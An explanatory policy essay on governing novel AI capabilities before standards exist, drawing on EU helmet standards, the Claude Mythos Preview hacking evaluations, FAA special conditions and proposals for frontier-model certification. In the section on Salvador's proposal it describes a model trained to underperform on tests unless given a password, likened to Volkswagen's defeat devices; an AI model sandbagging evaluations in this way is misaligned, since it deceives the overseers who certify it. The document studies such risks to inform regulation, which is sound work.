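# Governing novel AI capabilities before technical standards exist

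## What technical standards do in regulation, and what is missing without them

A technical standard is an agreed document that sets out how to build, test or manage something so that it meets a requirement. Most laws on risky technology depend on standards. Legislators write the requirement in general words, such as "safe" or "adequate", and committees of engineers turn those words into tests with numerical criteria. This works when a technology changes slowly enough for the committees to keep up.

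AI developers do not wait for standards to be written. A new model may have a novel capability, something it can do that the writers of existing rules and tests did not anticipate. The interim is the time from when such a capability appears until a usable standard covers it. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about what a regulator should do during the interim, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what a standard does for each of them.

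### From "adequate protection" to 250 g

Bicycle helmets sold in the EU fall under *Regulation (EU) 2016/425*, a law on personal protective equipment. Its Annex II requires equipment to provide "adequate protection" against the risk it is meant for, and anything that guards against impacts must be "sufficiently shock-absorbent" to prevent injury. The annex specifies no speed, force or test for impacts, so a manufacturer who read only the law would not know how thick to make the foam.

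The numbers are in EN 1078, *Helmets for pedal cyclists and for users of skateboards and roller skates* (2012), published by CEN, one of the European standards bodies. The standard covers the helmet's construction, shock absorption, chin strap and markings. *CE EN 1078 Bicycle Helmets*, by the helmet maker Sweet Protection, describes the main test. A laboratory fits the helmet on a metal head with an accelerometer inside and drops it onto a solid anvil at 5.42 metres per second, roughly the speed of a fall from one and a half metres. Testers repeat the drop with helmets they have heated, chilled or aged under ultraviolet light, and they strike the crown, sides, front and rear. The helmet fails if the peak acceleration in any impact exceeds 250 g (250 times the acceleration of gravity).

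A legal requirement leads to a standard, the standard to a test method, and the test method to a pass mark. Two other legal devices are connected to this sequence.

Conformity assessment is the procedure for checking whether a product meets the legal requirements. For equipment in the helmet's risk category, a notified body (an independent organisation that an EU state has designated for the job) examines the design, and the manufacturer then ensures that its production matches the approved type. If the notified body finds that the manufacturer has not met the requirements or the corresponding standard, it must withhold the certificate. For the lowest-risk equipment, the manufacturer does the whole assessment itself.

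EN 1078 is a harmonised standard, which means it was written at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. The EU's Official Journal has cited it under the current regulation since March 2018, so authorities must presume that a helmet that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called presumption of conformity. The Commission describes it as a shift in the burden of proof, because an authority that doubts a helmet must now disprove its conformity. Manufacturers may rely on other technical specifications instead. Authorities can still act against a helmet that passes every test but turns out to be dangerous, and they can also report that the standard itself is at fault.

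All this makes enforcement almost routine. Two regulators each needed only one sentence to state their grounds for acting on unsafe bicycle helmets. Ireland's consumer regulator, the CCPC, warned in its *Product Safety Information Notice on a PJT bicycle helmet sold on AliExpress* (2026) that one model absorbed too little impact, although shoppers in Ireland had bought only about four. A month earlier, the US product safety commission had announced a recall of about 520 helmets because they did not comply with the impact and certification requirements of the mandatory American standard (CPSC, *Bicycle Helmets Recalled Due to Risk of Serious Injury or Death*, 2026).

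### What each party lacks when the middle is missing

If a legal requirement has no standard, specified test or pass mark behind it, a developer can still run tests and pay for safeguards, but it cannot know when it has done enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy in which the AI company Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold and the necessary safeguards for a group of capabilities that could pose serious risks "are not clear at present". A cautious company may then spend far too much and a careless one may stop too early, and both can claim with equal justification to have complied.

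Without technical standards, a regulator loses the ability to refuse a product on stated grounds. When an EU state takes a helmet off the market despite the manufacturer's resistance, it has to tell the Commission and the other member states how the helmet allegedly fails to comply and what the manufacturer argued in reply. An official who blocks an AI model without a test to base the decision on can offer only a judgement that the model seems too dangerous. The developer can offer the opposite judgement, and a court would have little basis for choosing between them. An official who approves the model without a test has the same problem, because they cannot say what requirements it met.

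Without technical standards, an outside assessor has nothing to assess against. Assessors can still perform a model evaluation, which is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, and several organisations do this well. But a conformity assessment has to end in a verdict, and assessors can't reach one from an evaluation's measurements without a pass mark.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model (a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability) that it did not plan to make generally available. The model was exceptionally good at hacking because of its general ability to write code and reason. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had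 been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in the video program FFmpeg that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human steering.

Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June these partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and that the company extended access to about 150 more organisations.

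Anthropic's staff restricted the model based on their judgement of what it could do, not because a company rule required it. In the system card, the technical report that accompanies a model, Anthropic described "a striking leap" in hacking ability but noted that its decision to withhold the model did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks.

By 20 May many security professionals thought the alarm over Mythos had been overdone, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). The most careful public assessment of whether the leap was as large as Anthropic believed came on 11 June in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It distinguished finding a flaw in software from exploiting a flaw that someone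 has already found, two skills that the public argument had treated as one.

For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) into a single index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. That is a real jump, but a three-month lead would call for a rather different government response than a thirteen-month lead.

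Epoch AI had no benchmark left that was hard enough to separate the best models at finding flaws, so it turned to indirect evidence. At 21 notable organisations, recorded high and critical flaws exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and by 262% in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. On curl, a code library that other AI tools had reportedly already scanned, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the gain in exploiting flaws was large and the practical gain in finding them was unclear, but that the capabilities were not just hype.

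Some of the disagreement arose because testers had two versions of the model and people were comparing results from both. The earlier version performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the April version was much stronger. A test standard would ordinarily specify which version the laboratory has to examine.

### What no standard covered in April 2026

There was no agreed way to measure Mythos Preview's hacking ability. The model reached the ceiling of nearly all of Anthropic's hacking tests, and it solved every challenge the company ran from Cybench, a public benchmark, in every trial. Anthropic acknowledged that its assessments of what its models can do were coming to rely on subjective judgement more than on clear test results. The British government's AI Security Institute had built harder tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success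 rate on expert-level tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also ran the model through a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

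Such a measure also needs constant replacement, whereas a drop test for helmets can stay in use for decades. In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI hacking capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that pace too, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

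No one knew what level of capability was too much, either. A result of three complete attacks in ten attempts is precise, but it doesn't help an official decide whether to allow a release, because no document sets a limit. Developers' own frameworks do contain thresholds, but mostly in words. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that "meaningful uplift", a phrase companies use about help with biological weapons, identifies the right danger but lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement.

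Outsiders also had no accepted measure for judging whether Anthropic's safeguards were adequate, though the choices behind them may well be sensible. Anthropic monitored use of the model with classifiers, automated filters that flag suspicious requests, and sorted potential misuse into three categories by how likely it was to have an innocent purpose. It chose not to block flagged requests from its partners, because defenders need to do many of the same things as attackers. In October it moved to three tiers of access for security professionals who qualify.

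Standards for managing AI risk did exist, but Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that the main international ones address narrow AI (systems for a limited task) and were largely developed before general-purpose models emerged. They also find no stable scientific consensus on which to base new ones. The harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act are late, and they would not have filled the gap anyway, because the current drafts cover high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and not general-purpose models.

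### The missing failure rate

The lack of a pass mark extends well beyond hacking. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reviewed AI regulation in the EU, China and the United States, along with the Council of Europe's AI treaty, and found that no major jurisdiction has set a measurable acceptable failure rate for AI. Regulators require developers to manage risk and document how they do it. The paper describes existing AI standards as "almost exclusively process-based", meaning that they cover how an organisation works and contain little about how often its product may fail. It contrasts this with aviation, where a function on which an aircraft's safety depends, such as flight control, may fail with a probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ per hour, or once in a billion hours.

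Levy and Perl argue that a public authority has to choose such a number openly, because engineers cannot derive it. Like a speed limit, it expresses how much harm a society will accept in exchange for a benefit. They propose that the authority set the acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which it applies, and that the developer then test random samples from that range to show that the true rate is lower.

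The first half of this proposal is more convincing than the second. The procedure limits statistical error with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires about ln(100) / (2t²) samples for 99% confidence that the true rate exceeds the measured one by no more than t. For the aviation figure, t = 10⁻⁹, that is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples, far more than any laboratory could run. Levy and Perl concede that the inequality is very conservative and that one of the method's statistical assumptions often fails for language models. They illustrate the method with an automatic braking system but have not yet used it to certify a deployed product.

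Their method also leaves out deliberate misuse. People worried about Mythos Preview because it might do exactly what an attacker asked. A limit for that kind of risk would have to be a level of ability, or a probability that someone uses the ability to cause serious harm, and governments have not set such a limit either.

### Four positions on the interim

Some people want regulators to write one-off conditions for each novel system, as aviation authorities do with "special conditions" for aircraft features that their general rules don't cover. Others would put broad principles into law now and add detailed rules when more is known. A more cautious group, concerned largely about business, would postpone legal duties until developers have standards to follow. Others want the government to test models before release at its own discretion, without published criteria. By early May 2026, the White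 House was considering rules on the release of new models.

They differ on three questions. The first is whether a regulator can set sound conditions before tests exist. If it can, the case for waiting is much weaker. The second is how long the interim will last. A delay that does little harm over six months may be reckless over five years when AI hacking ability doubles in less than a year. The third is who should check compliance once a standard exists: a public authority, an independent body, or the developer itself.

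## Setting one-off conditions for each novel system

Aircraft makers regularly build features that existing safety rules don't cover. When this happens, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes a safety rule for that one design, called a special condition. This lets the FAA regulate the new feature without making the aircraft wait for a new general rule. Some people who work on AI policy want a regulator to treat AI models in much the same way, and the aviation procedure is detailed enough to show what that would involve.

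### From application to approval

To produce and sell a new aircraft design in the United States, a manufacturer needs a type certificate, the FAA's approval of the design. It usually consults the agency before applying. The FAA's *Order 8110.4C CHG 7* (2023), the manual for its certification staff, describes a type certification board, a management team that explains the process to the applicant, sets a schedule and resolves significant problems. The applicant must also submit a certification plan explaining how it intends to show compliance. The FAA used to only recommend that applicants share this plan.

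The two sides then settle the certification basis, the full list of requirements that the design must meet. For a large aeroplane, most of the list already exists in Part 25 of the FAA's regulations, which contains thousands of specific conditions. For example, from 400 feet after take-off, a twin-engine aeroplane must have an available climb gradient of at least 1.2%. FAA staff record the negotiation in documents called issue papers. *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes the first issue paper, called the G-1, as the slow part of certifying a novel design, because the designer and the agency go back and forth over which standards fit and the designer has to supply large amounts of data.

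Before setting one-off conditions for an aircraft, the FAA must formally find under *Special conditions* (14 CFR 21.16) that its existing rules lack adequate or appropriate safety standards because of a "novel or unusual design feature". Novelty alone is not enough, since existing rules may already cover the new feature. An outdated rule is not enough either, unless it doesn't work because of something new about the aircraft.

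The FAA next drafts the condition, publishes the draft and invites anyone to comment. Under the FAA's *General Rulemaking Procedures* (2000), known as Part 11, a special condition is a regulation, although it applies to only one design. US administrative law does not require agencies to consult the public on a rule for a single party, but the FAA does so anyway. It can skip comments on the draft if they would significantly delay deliveries of the aircraft, or if the public has already had a chance to comment on a nearly identical condition. In those cases, it invites comments when it publishes the final text. The FAA keeps proprietary information out of the public file, and when it asks for sensitive security information it provides a separate, non-public docket.

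Once final, the special condition becomes part of the certification basis and binds the applicant like any other requirement. According to the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2006), a notice about gusts and the Airbus A380, the condition also applies to any model with the same novel feature that the manufacturer later adds to the same type certificate.

The applicant and the agency still have to agree on a means of compliance, which is the test, analysis or design method that will show that the aircraft meets each requirement. A special condition may set a requirement before anyone has run the test needed to show compliance. The applicant carries out the agreed work and argues from the results that the design complies. FAA staff check the argument and repeat a sample of the tests, and FAA pilots fly the aircraft to verify the flight data. If they find that the design complies with the whole certification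 basis, the FAA issues the type certificate, along with limits on how operators may use the aircraft.

### As safe as the existing rules

A special condition must contain the standards needed to establish "a level of safety equivalent to that established in the regulations". This benchmark makes the FAA's task much easier, because the officials who wrote the general rules already decided how much risk the public should bear. For each new design, the FAA only has to work out what would make the unusual aircraft as safe as an ordinary one.

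People often confuse special conditions with the FAA's other ways of departing from its general rules. A special condition adds a requirement where the rules have a gap, while an exemption relieves an applicant of an existing rule after the applicant petitions for it. An equivalent-safety finding leaves the requirements unchanged, but the FAA accepts that another feature or standard gives the same protection as a rule the applicant does not meet to the letter. The FAA records its reasons for the finding in a memorandum under its *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers* (2014).

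Some aircraft fit no existing category of rules. Powered-lift aircraft, for example, take off vertically like a helicopter and then fly on wings. Section 21.17(b) allows the FAA to assemble a certification basis for them from the rules for small aeroplanes, large aeroplanes and helicopters. This is harder than filling one gap in an otherwise complete rulebook. Inman and colleagues report that the chair of a December 2025 congressional hearing on new electric vertical take-off aircraft complained that nobody had yet obtained a type certificate for one, and that manufacturers complained about missing standards and an opaque process.

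### Stairs, gusts and radar on the Airbus A380

The FAA certification basis for the Airbus A380, the world's largest passenger aircraft, includes 32 special conditions. One covers the stairways between the aircraft's two full passenger decks, and another covers how it protects occupants in a crash. Others deal with strong electromagnetic fields, such as those from radar, and with the "alpha floor" system, which automatically increases engine thrust when the aircraft comes close to stalling.

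The FAA wrote these conditions while Airbus was testing the aircraft. The A380 first flew in April 2005, and the FAA published proposed conditions for it that August. It published the final conditions on stairways in September 2006, about three months before the aircraft received its type certificate. These kept the general requirements on evacuation and emergency exits in force and added rules on stairs. The FAA noted that the document was "not a rule of general applicability".

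The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has an equivalent procedure and also uses the name "special condition". It records each issue in a Certification Review Item. EASA's published selection of special conditions, deviations and equivalent-safety findings for the A380 runs to 339 pages and covers subjects from stalling speeds to the movement of cockpit controls.

The thirty-two special conditions were added to thousands of ordinary requirements. Even for a very unusual aircraft, the FAA already had rules for almost everything. An AI regulator today would have almost no ordinary requirements to build on, so its position would be closer to that of the officials trying to certify powered-lift aircraft.

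### Why copy the method for AI

The best argument for one-off conditions is that the regulator doesn't have to guess what models will be able to do in three years, as someone writing a general rule on AI must. The regulator has a narrower question to answer and better evidence, because it can examine a particular model, put questions to the developer, and consult a list of the things the model turned out to do.

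A special condition would also give developers, officials and outside assessors the pass mark they lack during the interim. Even opponents of licensing see some value in this. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that under the White House's vetting of frontier models, nobody knew what would make a withheld model safe enough to release. It accepted that an established approval process, whatever its other faults, has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, so its results are more predictable.

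Requiring approval also shifts the job of producing evidence to companies. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) draws on legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's argument that little was known about how drugs worked until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, made companies find out. A company that can't sell its product without evidence has a strong reason to produce some. Fines are a weaker incentive because large technology firms can budget for them in advance.

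One-off conditions can also turn into general rules. If the FAA writes the same special condition for several aircraft, it has in effect drafted a standard and tried it out. A bill before the US Congress, S. 3885, would require the agency to have a stable policy for new kinds of aircraft on subjects that often come up in special conditions and issue papers. A Senate committee approved an amended version in July 2026. The bill would also make the FAA publish expected timelines for each stage, although the committee made them non-binding.

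### Salvador's certification process for frontier models

The most detailed AI version of the procedure is in *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024). Cole Salvador, then a Harvard undergraduate, adapted the FAA's type certification process stage by stage to frontier model development. A developer would need permission from a hypothetical Federal AI Administration to train a model, and again to deploy it.

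A developer planning a model would report how much computing power it intended to use. The full process would apply above 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), a figure from a 2023 executive order that President Trump later revoked. The agency could also apply the process to a smaller model if its design had novel features, such as a new architecture or an unusual projected capability. This exception is the part of the proposal closest to the FAA's test of a novel or unusual feature, but it looks fragile. Developers would have to report only their computing power, so the agency would depend on informal conversations to learn about anything else, and a company just under the threshold would have little reason to start one.

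A certification board of agency officials and independent machine-learning experts would oversee the project and decide how closely to be involved. To get permission to train the model, the developer would give the board a full description of it, a training timeline, and the measures for keeping it safe and protecting it from theft. The developer would also forecast the model's capabilities at several checkpoints (versions saved partway through training), with a range for each forecast.

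During training, the developer would test each checkpoint and compare the results with the forecasts. If the model exceeded the forecast range, the developer would have to revise its later forecasts and perhaps strengthen its security. The board could pause training in an extreme case, for example if a model matched the best in the world after a third of its training and was still improving fast. Salvador argues that developers would try to forecast accurately, because a forecast that is too high means paying for unnecessary safeguards and one that is too low risks a pause.

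This is a clever way to find novel capabilities early, since a capability that nobody forecast is almost by definition novel. But it works only for abilities that somebody thinks to test. Salvador concedes that the forecasting methods, which extrapolate performance from computing power, may miss abilities that appear suddenly.

While training continued, the agency would write the certification basis, which is the list of requirements for deployment, and the developer would plan an experiment for each requirement. General requirements would come from a federal code, and special conditions would cover whatever was new. In Salvador's example, evaluators learn during training that a model will be able to navigate the internet by itself. The agency adds a condition that the model must reliably obey robots.txt files, in which website owners state where automated visitors may go, and the developer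 must design new experiments to show that it does.

After training, the developer would run the experiments, using the best available methods to draw out worst-case behaviour. If a requirement was too abstract for a single test, the developer would combine results from several sources into a structured argument. The agency would have full access to the model, watch some experiments and secretly choose others to repeat. It would then issue a deployment card stating where and how the developer could offer the model, and any other deployment would be illegal.

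A developer whose model failed a requirement could change the model, but it would then have to repeat many of the tests. It could instead ask for a narrower deployment in which the requirement did not apply. Anthropic voluntarily chose a narrower deployment when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners.

After deployment, the agency and the developer would retest the model periodically, because new software built around a model can make it more capable even if the model doesn't change. The developer would report harms and near misses to a central database. Inspectors could visit, and the agency could fine the developer or suspend or revoke the certificate. Salvador does not ask for regular renewal of the certificate, because models go out of date quickly.

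### Demonstrable, specific and comprehensive

The whole process depends on the list of requirements. Salvador does not attempt to write this list, but sets three criteria that any such list should meet.

Each requirement should be demonstrable, meaning that a test exists or is in development that reliably distinguishes models that meet it from models that don't. Each should also be specific and as quantitative as possible, for example a maximum rate of harmful answers on a named bias benchmark. Together, the requirements should be comprehensive, so that a model that meets all of them is ready for release.

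These demands conflict. A regulator can make a list specific by including only what it knows how to measure, but the list will then omit whatever is difficult to measure. Salvador warns that very specific requirements can create an illusion of safety, and proposes starting with broader requirements and tightening them with experience. That is somewhat closer to the second of the four positions, principles first, and it weakens the promise that a developer will know exactly what it has to show.

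Aviation copes with the tension partly because its engineers have had many decades to list what goes wrong. For example, one FAA rule requires an emergency way for a flight attendant to enter the cockpit if the pilots are incapacitated. Nobody has a comparably good list of failures for frontier models.

### The problems Salvador concedes

*Certified Safe* acknowledges twelve practical challenges and rates five of them "deep", meaning that approval regulation will not work without significant further research.

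Two of the five difficulties are specifying a complete list of requirements and showing that a model meets each one. Regulators may miss harms that nobody has yet experienced, and failures that look harmless on their own may combine into a serious one.

Developers could also deploy models without authorisation. A developer could win approval for one model and quietly offer a different one, or copy a model after training and use it inside the company before anyone had certified it. It could also train a model to act less capable than it is unless the user enters a password. Salvador compares this with Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests. Regulators learned the truth when an employee defied instructions and told them, so the proposal strongly emphasises protecting whistleblowers.

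The computing threshold also goes out of date. Training a model with the capabilities that the threshold implied cost more than $150 million in 2024. Salvador cites a projection that the cost will fall to about $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030. The agency would then want to raise the threshold to keep its workload manageable, but also to lower it to cover efficient but dangerous models. One suggestion is a set of tiers with lighter duties at the bottom, but Salvador leaves the problem open.

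The fifth challenge is delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* repeats President Trump's description of drug approval as "slow and burdensome" and calls the FDA a particularly poor template for AI. Salvador answers that agencies get faster with practice, as the FDA did when its median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. But even 11 months would be a very long time to hold back a frontier model. A better answer in the proposal is to write the requirements during training, when the developer would be waiting anyway. This would save time on paperwork, but problems that testers discovered at the end could still delay release.

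Salvador is less sure how much staffing matters. The FAA's certification service has more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other experts. Only about 5% of people with doctorates in AI work in government. An AI agency would have far fewer products to examine but would need staff who could argue with a developer's best researchers.

### Carpenter and Ezell on the pitfalls of approval

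Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a well-known study of the FDA, examined the idea with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). Salvador discusses their paper at length and thanks them both for comments.

Carpenter and Ezell see advantages in approval. A regulator usually demands more proof than a company would ask of itself, so companies test more. Drug companies also profit more from new products than from old ones, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge their next product. Salvador thinks this incentive is even stronger in AI, where competitors overtake a leading model within a year.

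Carpenter and Ezell's main objection is that approval suits "large samples and well-defined risks", which AI lacks. The FDA can estimate how often a drug will damage the heart because it has a century of experience and trials with thousands of patients. Frontier models have no such record. Carpenter and Ezell also warn that regulators tend to assume that the worst harm they have seen is the worst that can happen. They doubt that an agency could trust test data from companies with so much to gain, and they suggest that there may be too many developers to supervise.

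Salvador replies that a regulator may not need precise probabilities. It could set a ceiling on clearly unacceptable risk and require developers to reduce the remaining risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Large numbers of experiments in sealed test environments might also make up for some of the missing experience. To guard against dishonest data, officials would watch experiments, repeat some of them and build up their own private tests. Salvador expects the number of developers to stay small because frontier models are expensive, but this is less reassuring because the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability is falling. Salvador accepts the warning about past harms as part of the unsolved problem of writing a complete list.

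The objection about samples is weaker against the FAA's method than against the FDA's. Before approving an aircraft design, the FAA tests a few prototypes rather than thousands of copies, and relies on engineers' understanding of why structures break and engines fail. This method is hard to apply to frontier models because nobody understands them nearly that well. Testers can get a large sample fairly easily by running a model thousands of times, but they have much less reason to believe that the sample resembles what users and attackers will do. A special condition for AI therefore has to specify in some detail who runs the tests and how hard they try.

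### A condition for unforeseen hacking ability

The condition below, including its numbers, is invented for illustration. It is for a case where a developer forecast modest hacking ability for a new model, but tests late in training showed much more.

| Part | Draft text |
| --- | --- |
| Finding of novelty | The model completes multi-stage attacks on simulated company networks without human help. The existing requirements on misuse assume that a skilled person directs each stage, so they do not contain adequate standards for this model. |
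| Safety objective | General release must not make serious attacks on well-maintained systems more likely than they are with the models generally available on the date of this condition. |
| Evidence required | Either: in 100 attempts on each test network, with safeguards switched off, the model does no better than the best of those models. Or: with safeguards switched on, independent testers fail in 300 attempts to obtain prohibited help. The developer must submit the exact version it will release. |
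| Deployment limits | Until the agency accepts the evidence, only vetted organisations that maintain or defend software may use the model. The developer logs all use, including its own, keeps the model's files at approved sites and reports serious misuse within 24 hours. |
| Expiry | The permission for limited use ends after six months unless the agency renews it. |

In its finding, the agency identifies one ability and explains why the current requirements do not cover it. A developer could dispute either point with evidence, which would not be possible if the agency had merely called the model too powerful.

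The safety objective was the hardest part to write. The FAA can require the same level of safety as its existing rules provide, but there are hardly any AI rules to which a new model could be equivalent. The draft instead compares a new model's risk with the risk from models already on the market. It fixes the comparison to one date, because otherwise each model could be slightly more dangerous than the last and still pass. This is a worse benchmark than the FAA's because it treats today's risk as acceptable only because it already exists, and no public authority has ever decided that it is. No one can directly measure how much more likely a model makes an attack, so the evidence has to rely on the model's abilities and safeguards.

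The number of attempts matters because a small sample gives an imprecise estimate. If a model completes three simulated attacks in ten attempts, as Mythos Preview did in the British government's test, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, it narrows to about 21% to 40%. For the safeguards, no failures in 300 attempts would give 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 1%, if the attempts are independent and typical of real misuse. Real attackers don't meet that assumption, because if one finds a method that works, others will copy it. The 300 attempts are therefore a minimum, and the agency would still need the developer to monitor use after release.

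The agency could publish nearly all of this, but it would have to keep the test networks and the testers' methods confidential, for security and so that developers could not train their models on them. The FAA's non-public docket for sensitive security information is a precedent.

Aviation also has precedents for the deployment limits. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use AI models internally, notes that a manufacturer needs an experimental certificate to flight-test a new aircraft, and that the certificate restricts how it may use the aircraft. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) uses the same comparison to argue that regulation can reasonably begin before a product is on sale, because research on a dangerous object creates risks of its own. For this reason, the draft applies its limits to the developer's own use. Anthropic voluntarily adopted some similar limits for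 Mythos Preview, but a company can relax voluntary limits at any time.

The expiry date departs from both the FAA's special conditions and Salvador's proposal. The danger from a model's hacking ability changes as defenders make repairs and other models improve, whereas a stairway on an A380 is equally dangerous whatever aircraft other companies build. If hacking abilities double every 4.7 months, as the British institute estimated in February 2026, they grow about 2.4-fold in six months and almost sixfold in a year, so a condition could be badly wrong a year after it is written.

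Under the draft, the permission expires, so the restrictions do not lapse if nobody acts. This resembles the FAA's provisional type certificate, which approves a design for a limited time and for limited operations while the agency completes its findings. The expiry date gives the developer a reason to produce the evidence promptly. But a slow agency could cut off people who are using the model to repair software, through no fault of theirs or the developer's. A better version might automatically extend the limited access for a month or two if the agency missed its own deadline, without admitting new users.

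## Requiring broad principles first and detailed rules later

To write a sound special condition, a regulator must know what would make the new model safe. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, doubt that any regulator knows this about frontier AI yet. They recommend that legislators start with high-level principles, regulators closely supervise how developers follow them, and detailed rules come later, as good practice emerges. The EU and three American states now have laws that partly resemble this approach and provide some evidence of how it works.

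### Rules, principles and the range between them

A rule, such as a speed limit, specifies exactly what people must do. A principle, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", states an aim and lets people decide how to meet it. For frontier AI, a principle might require systems to be safe and secure, while a rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities under a named protocol. Other fields already use principles. British financial firms, for example, must show that treating customers fairly is central to their business.

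Companies and officials can easily tell whether a company has followed a detailed rule, which keeps enforcement costs low. But the rule's drafters must know in advance what behaviour is good enough. Rules on new technology also go out of date quickly, and they encourage companies to tick boxes or look for loopholes. Schuett and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen's diesel engines, a case that also worries Salvador.

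Legislators can write a principle before anyone knows what counts as good behaviour, and leave companies to work that out. But principles create uncertainty, and officials must judge each case separately, which costs more and can produce arbitrary results. If a company's interpretation turns out badly, it may also be unclear who was responsible.

Most laws fall between these extremes, and requirements within the same law can fall at different points. A requirement can also become more or less specific over time. Schuett and colleagues expect frontier AI regulation to move towards rules, but US nuclear regulation went the other way. Officials began with specific requirements for power plants, but found that these were burdensome and had not prevented accidents such as Three Mile Island. They began moving towards principles in the 1990s. Those officials had started with more expertise than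 the industry because the military had developed the technology, whereas AI regulators are starting with less expertise than the industry.

### How specific, and who decides

Schuett and colleagues propose a two-step method. In the first step, policymakers set a limit on how specific a requirement should be by asking how well anyone understands the risk, whether it is clear what behaviour would reduce it, how important legal certainty is, and how closely the companies' interests match the public's.

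The next step is to decide whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body should supply the detail. The choice depends on who has the expertise and information, how often the requirement will need updating, whose incentives fit its purpose, and whether the delegating body can supervise the one that takes on the task. For example, a regulator should hesitate to leave important details to a standards committee that industry dominates and that works in private. The regulator can keep some control by deciding for itself whether meeting the committee's standard counts as complying with the law.

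Conflicts between companies' interests and the public's are not a clear reason to prefer either principles or rules. A company with such a conflict will interpret principles in its own favour, but it will also exploit gaps in rules. Schuett and colleagues admit that they do not know which consideration is stronger and conclude only that frontier developers need close supervision. Their proposal therefore depends heavily on the quality of the supervisor.

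They apply the method to nine safety practices from a list the British government published in 2023. One is to have what they call a responsible capability scaling policy, the kind of document that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind call a safety framework or something similar. In it, a developer names capabilities that would require extra safeguards, describes those safeguards, and commits to testing for the capabilities. The developer also promises to pause development and deployment if it cannot put the safeguards in place.

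Schuett and colleagues propose that the law require such a policy but leave most of its content open, because experts disagree widely about which safeguards suit which capabilities. They suggest that legislation could be at least as specific as the commitments that 16 companies made at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. These included a promise not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep its risks below the thresholds it had set.

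They would also keep requirements on model evaluations abstract, even in voluntary standards. The difficulty is elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do by giving it tools, better instructions or further training. The best techniques can differ a lot between models, and a developer's staff usually know its models best. If this is right, a test fixed in advance by a special condition may underestimate what the model can do.

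Schuett and colleagues think, however, that regulators can write quite specific reporting rules now, without a standards body. This is because governments know fairly well what information they want from developers, many companies already publish summaries of their models' abilities and limits, and companies have commercial reasons to withhold information. Security falls in between, because attacks on AI systems are still poorly understood but national security agencies know a lot about protecting secrets.

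### Seven assumptions, two years later

Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind their recommendation and accept that relying more on rules might be better if any of them is wrong.

| Assumption | How it looks after the events of 2025 and 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| A. People understand the risks poorly, and the risks change fast. | Stronger. The British AI Security Institute's estimates of how fast hacking ability grows soon proved too low. |
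| B. Many safety practices are still new. | Stronger. Mythos Preview reached the ceiling of nearly all of Anthropic's hacking tests. |
| C. Developers are best placed to improve safety practices. | Somewhat weaker. The British institute had harder hacking tests ready when Anthropic's were running out. |
| D. Developers' incentives do not match the public interest. | Mostly stronger. Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause, although OpenAI later held back a model. |
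| E. Regulators have limited expertise and information. | Mixed. The British government can test frontier models itself, but the EU's enforcement office is short of staff. |
| F. Regulators are better at judging companies' practices than at writing detailed rules. | Largely untested. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026. |
| G. Frontier developers can handle legal uncertainty. | True of the largest companies, but more companies are now involved. |

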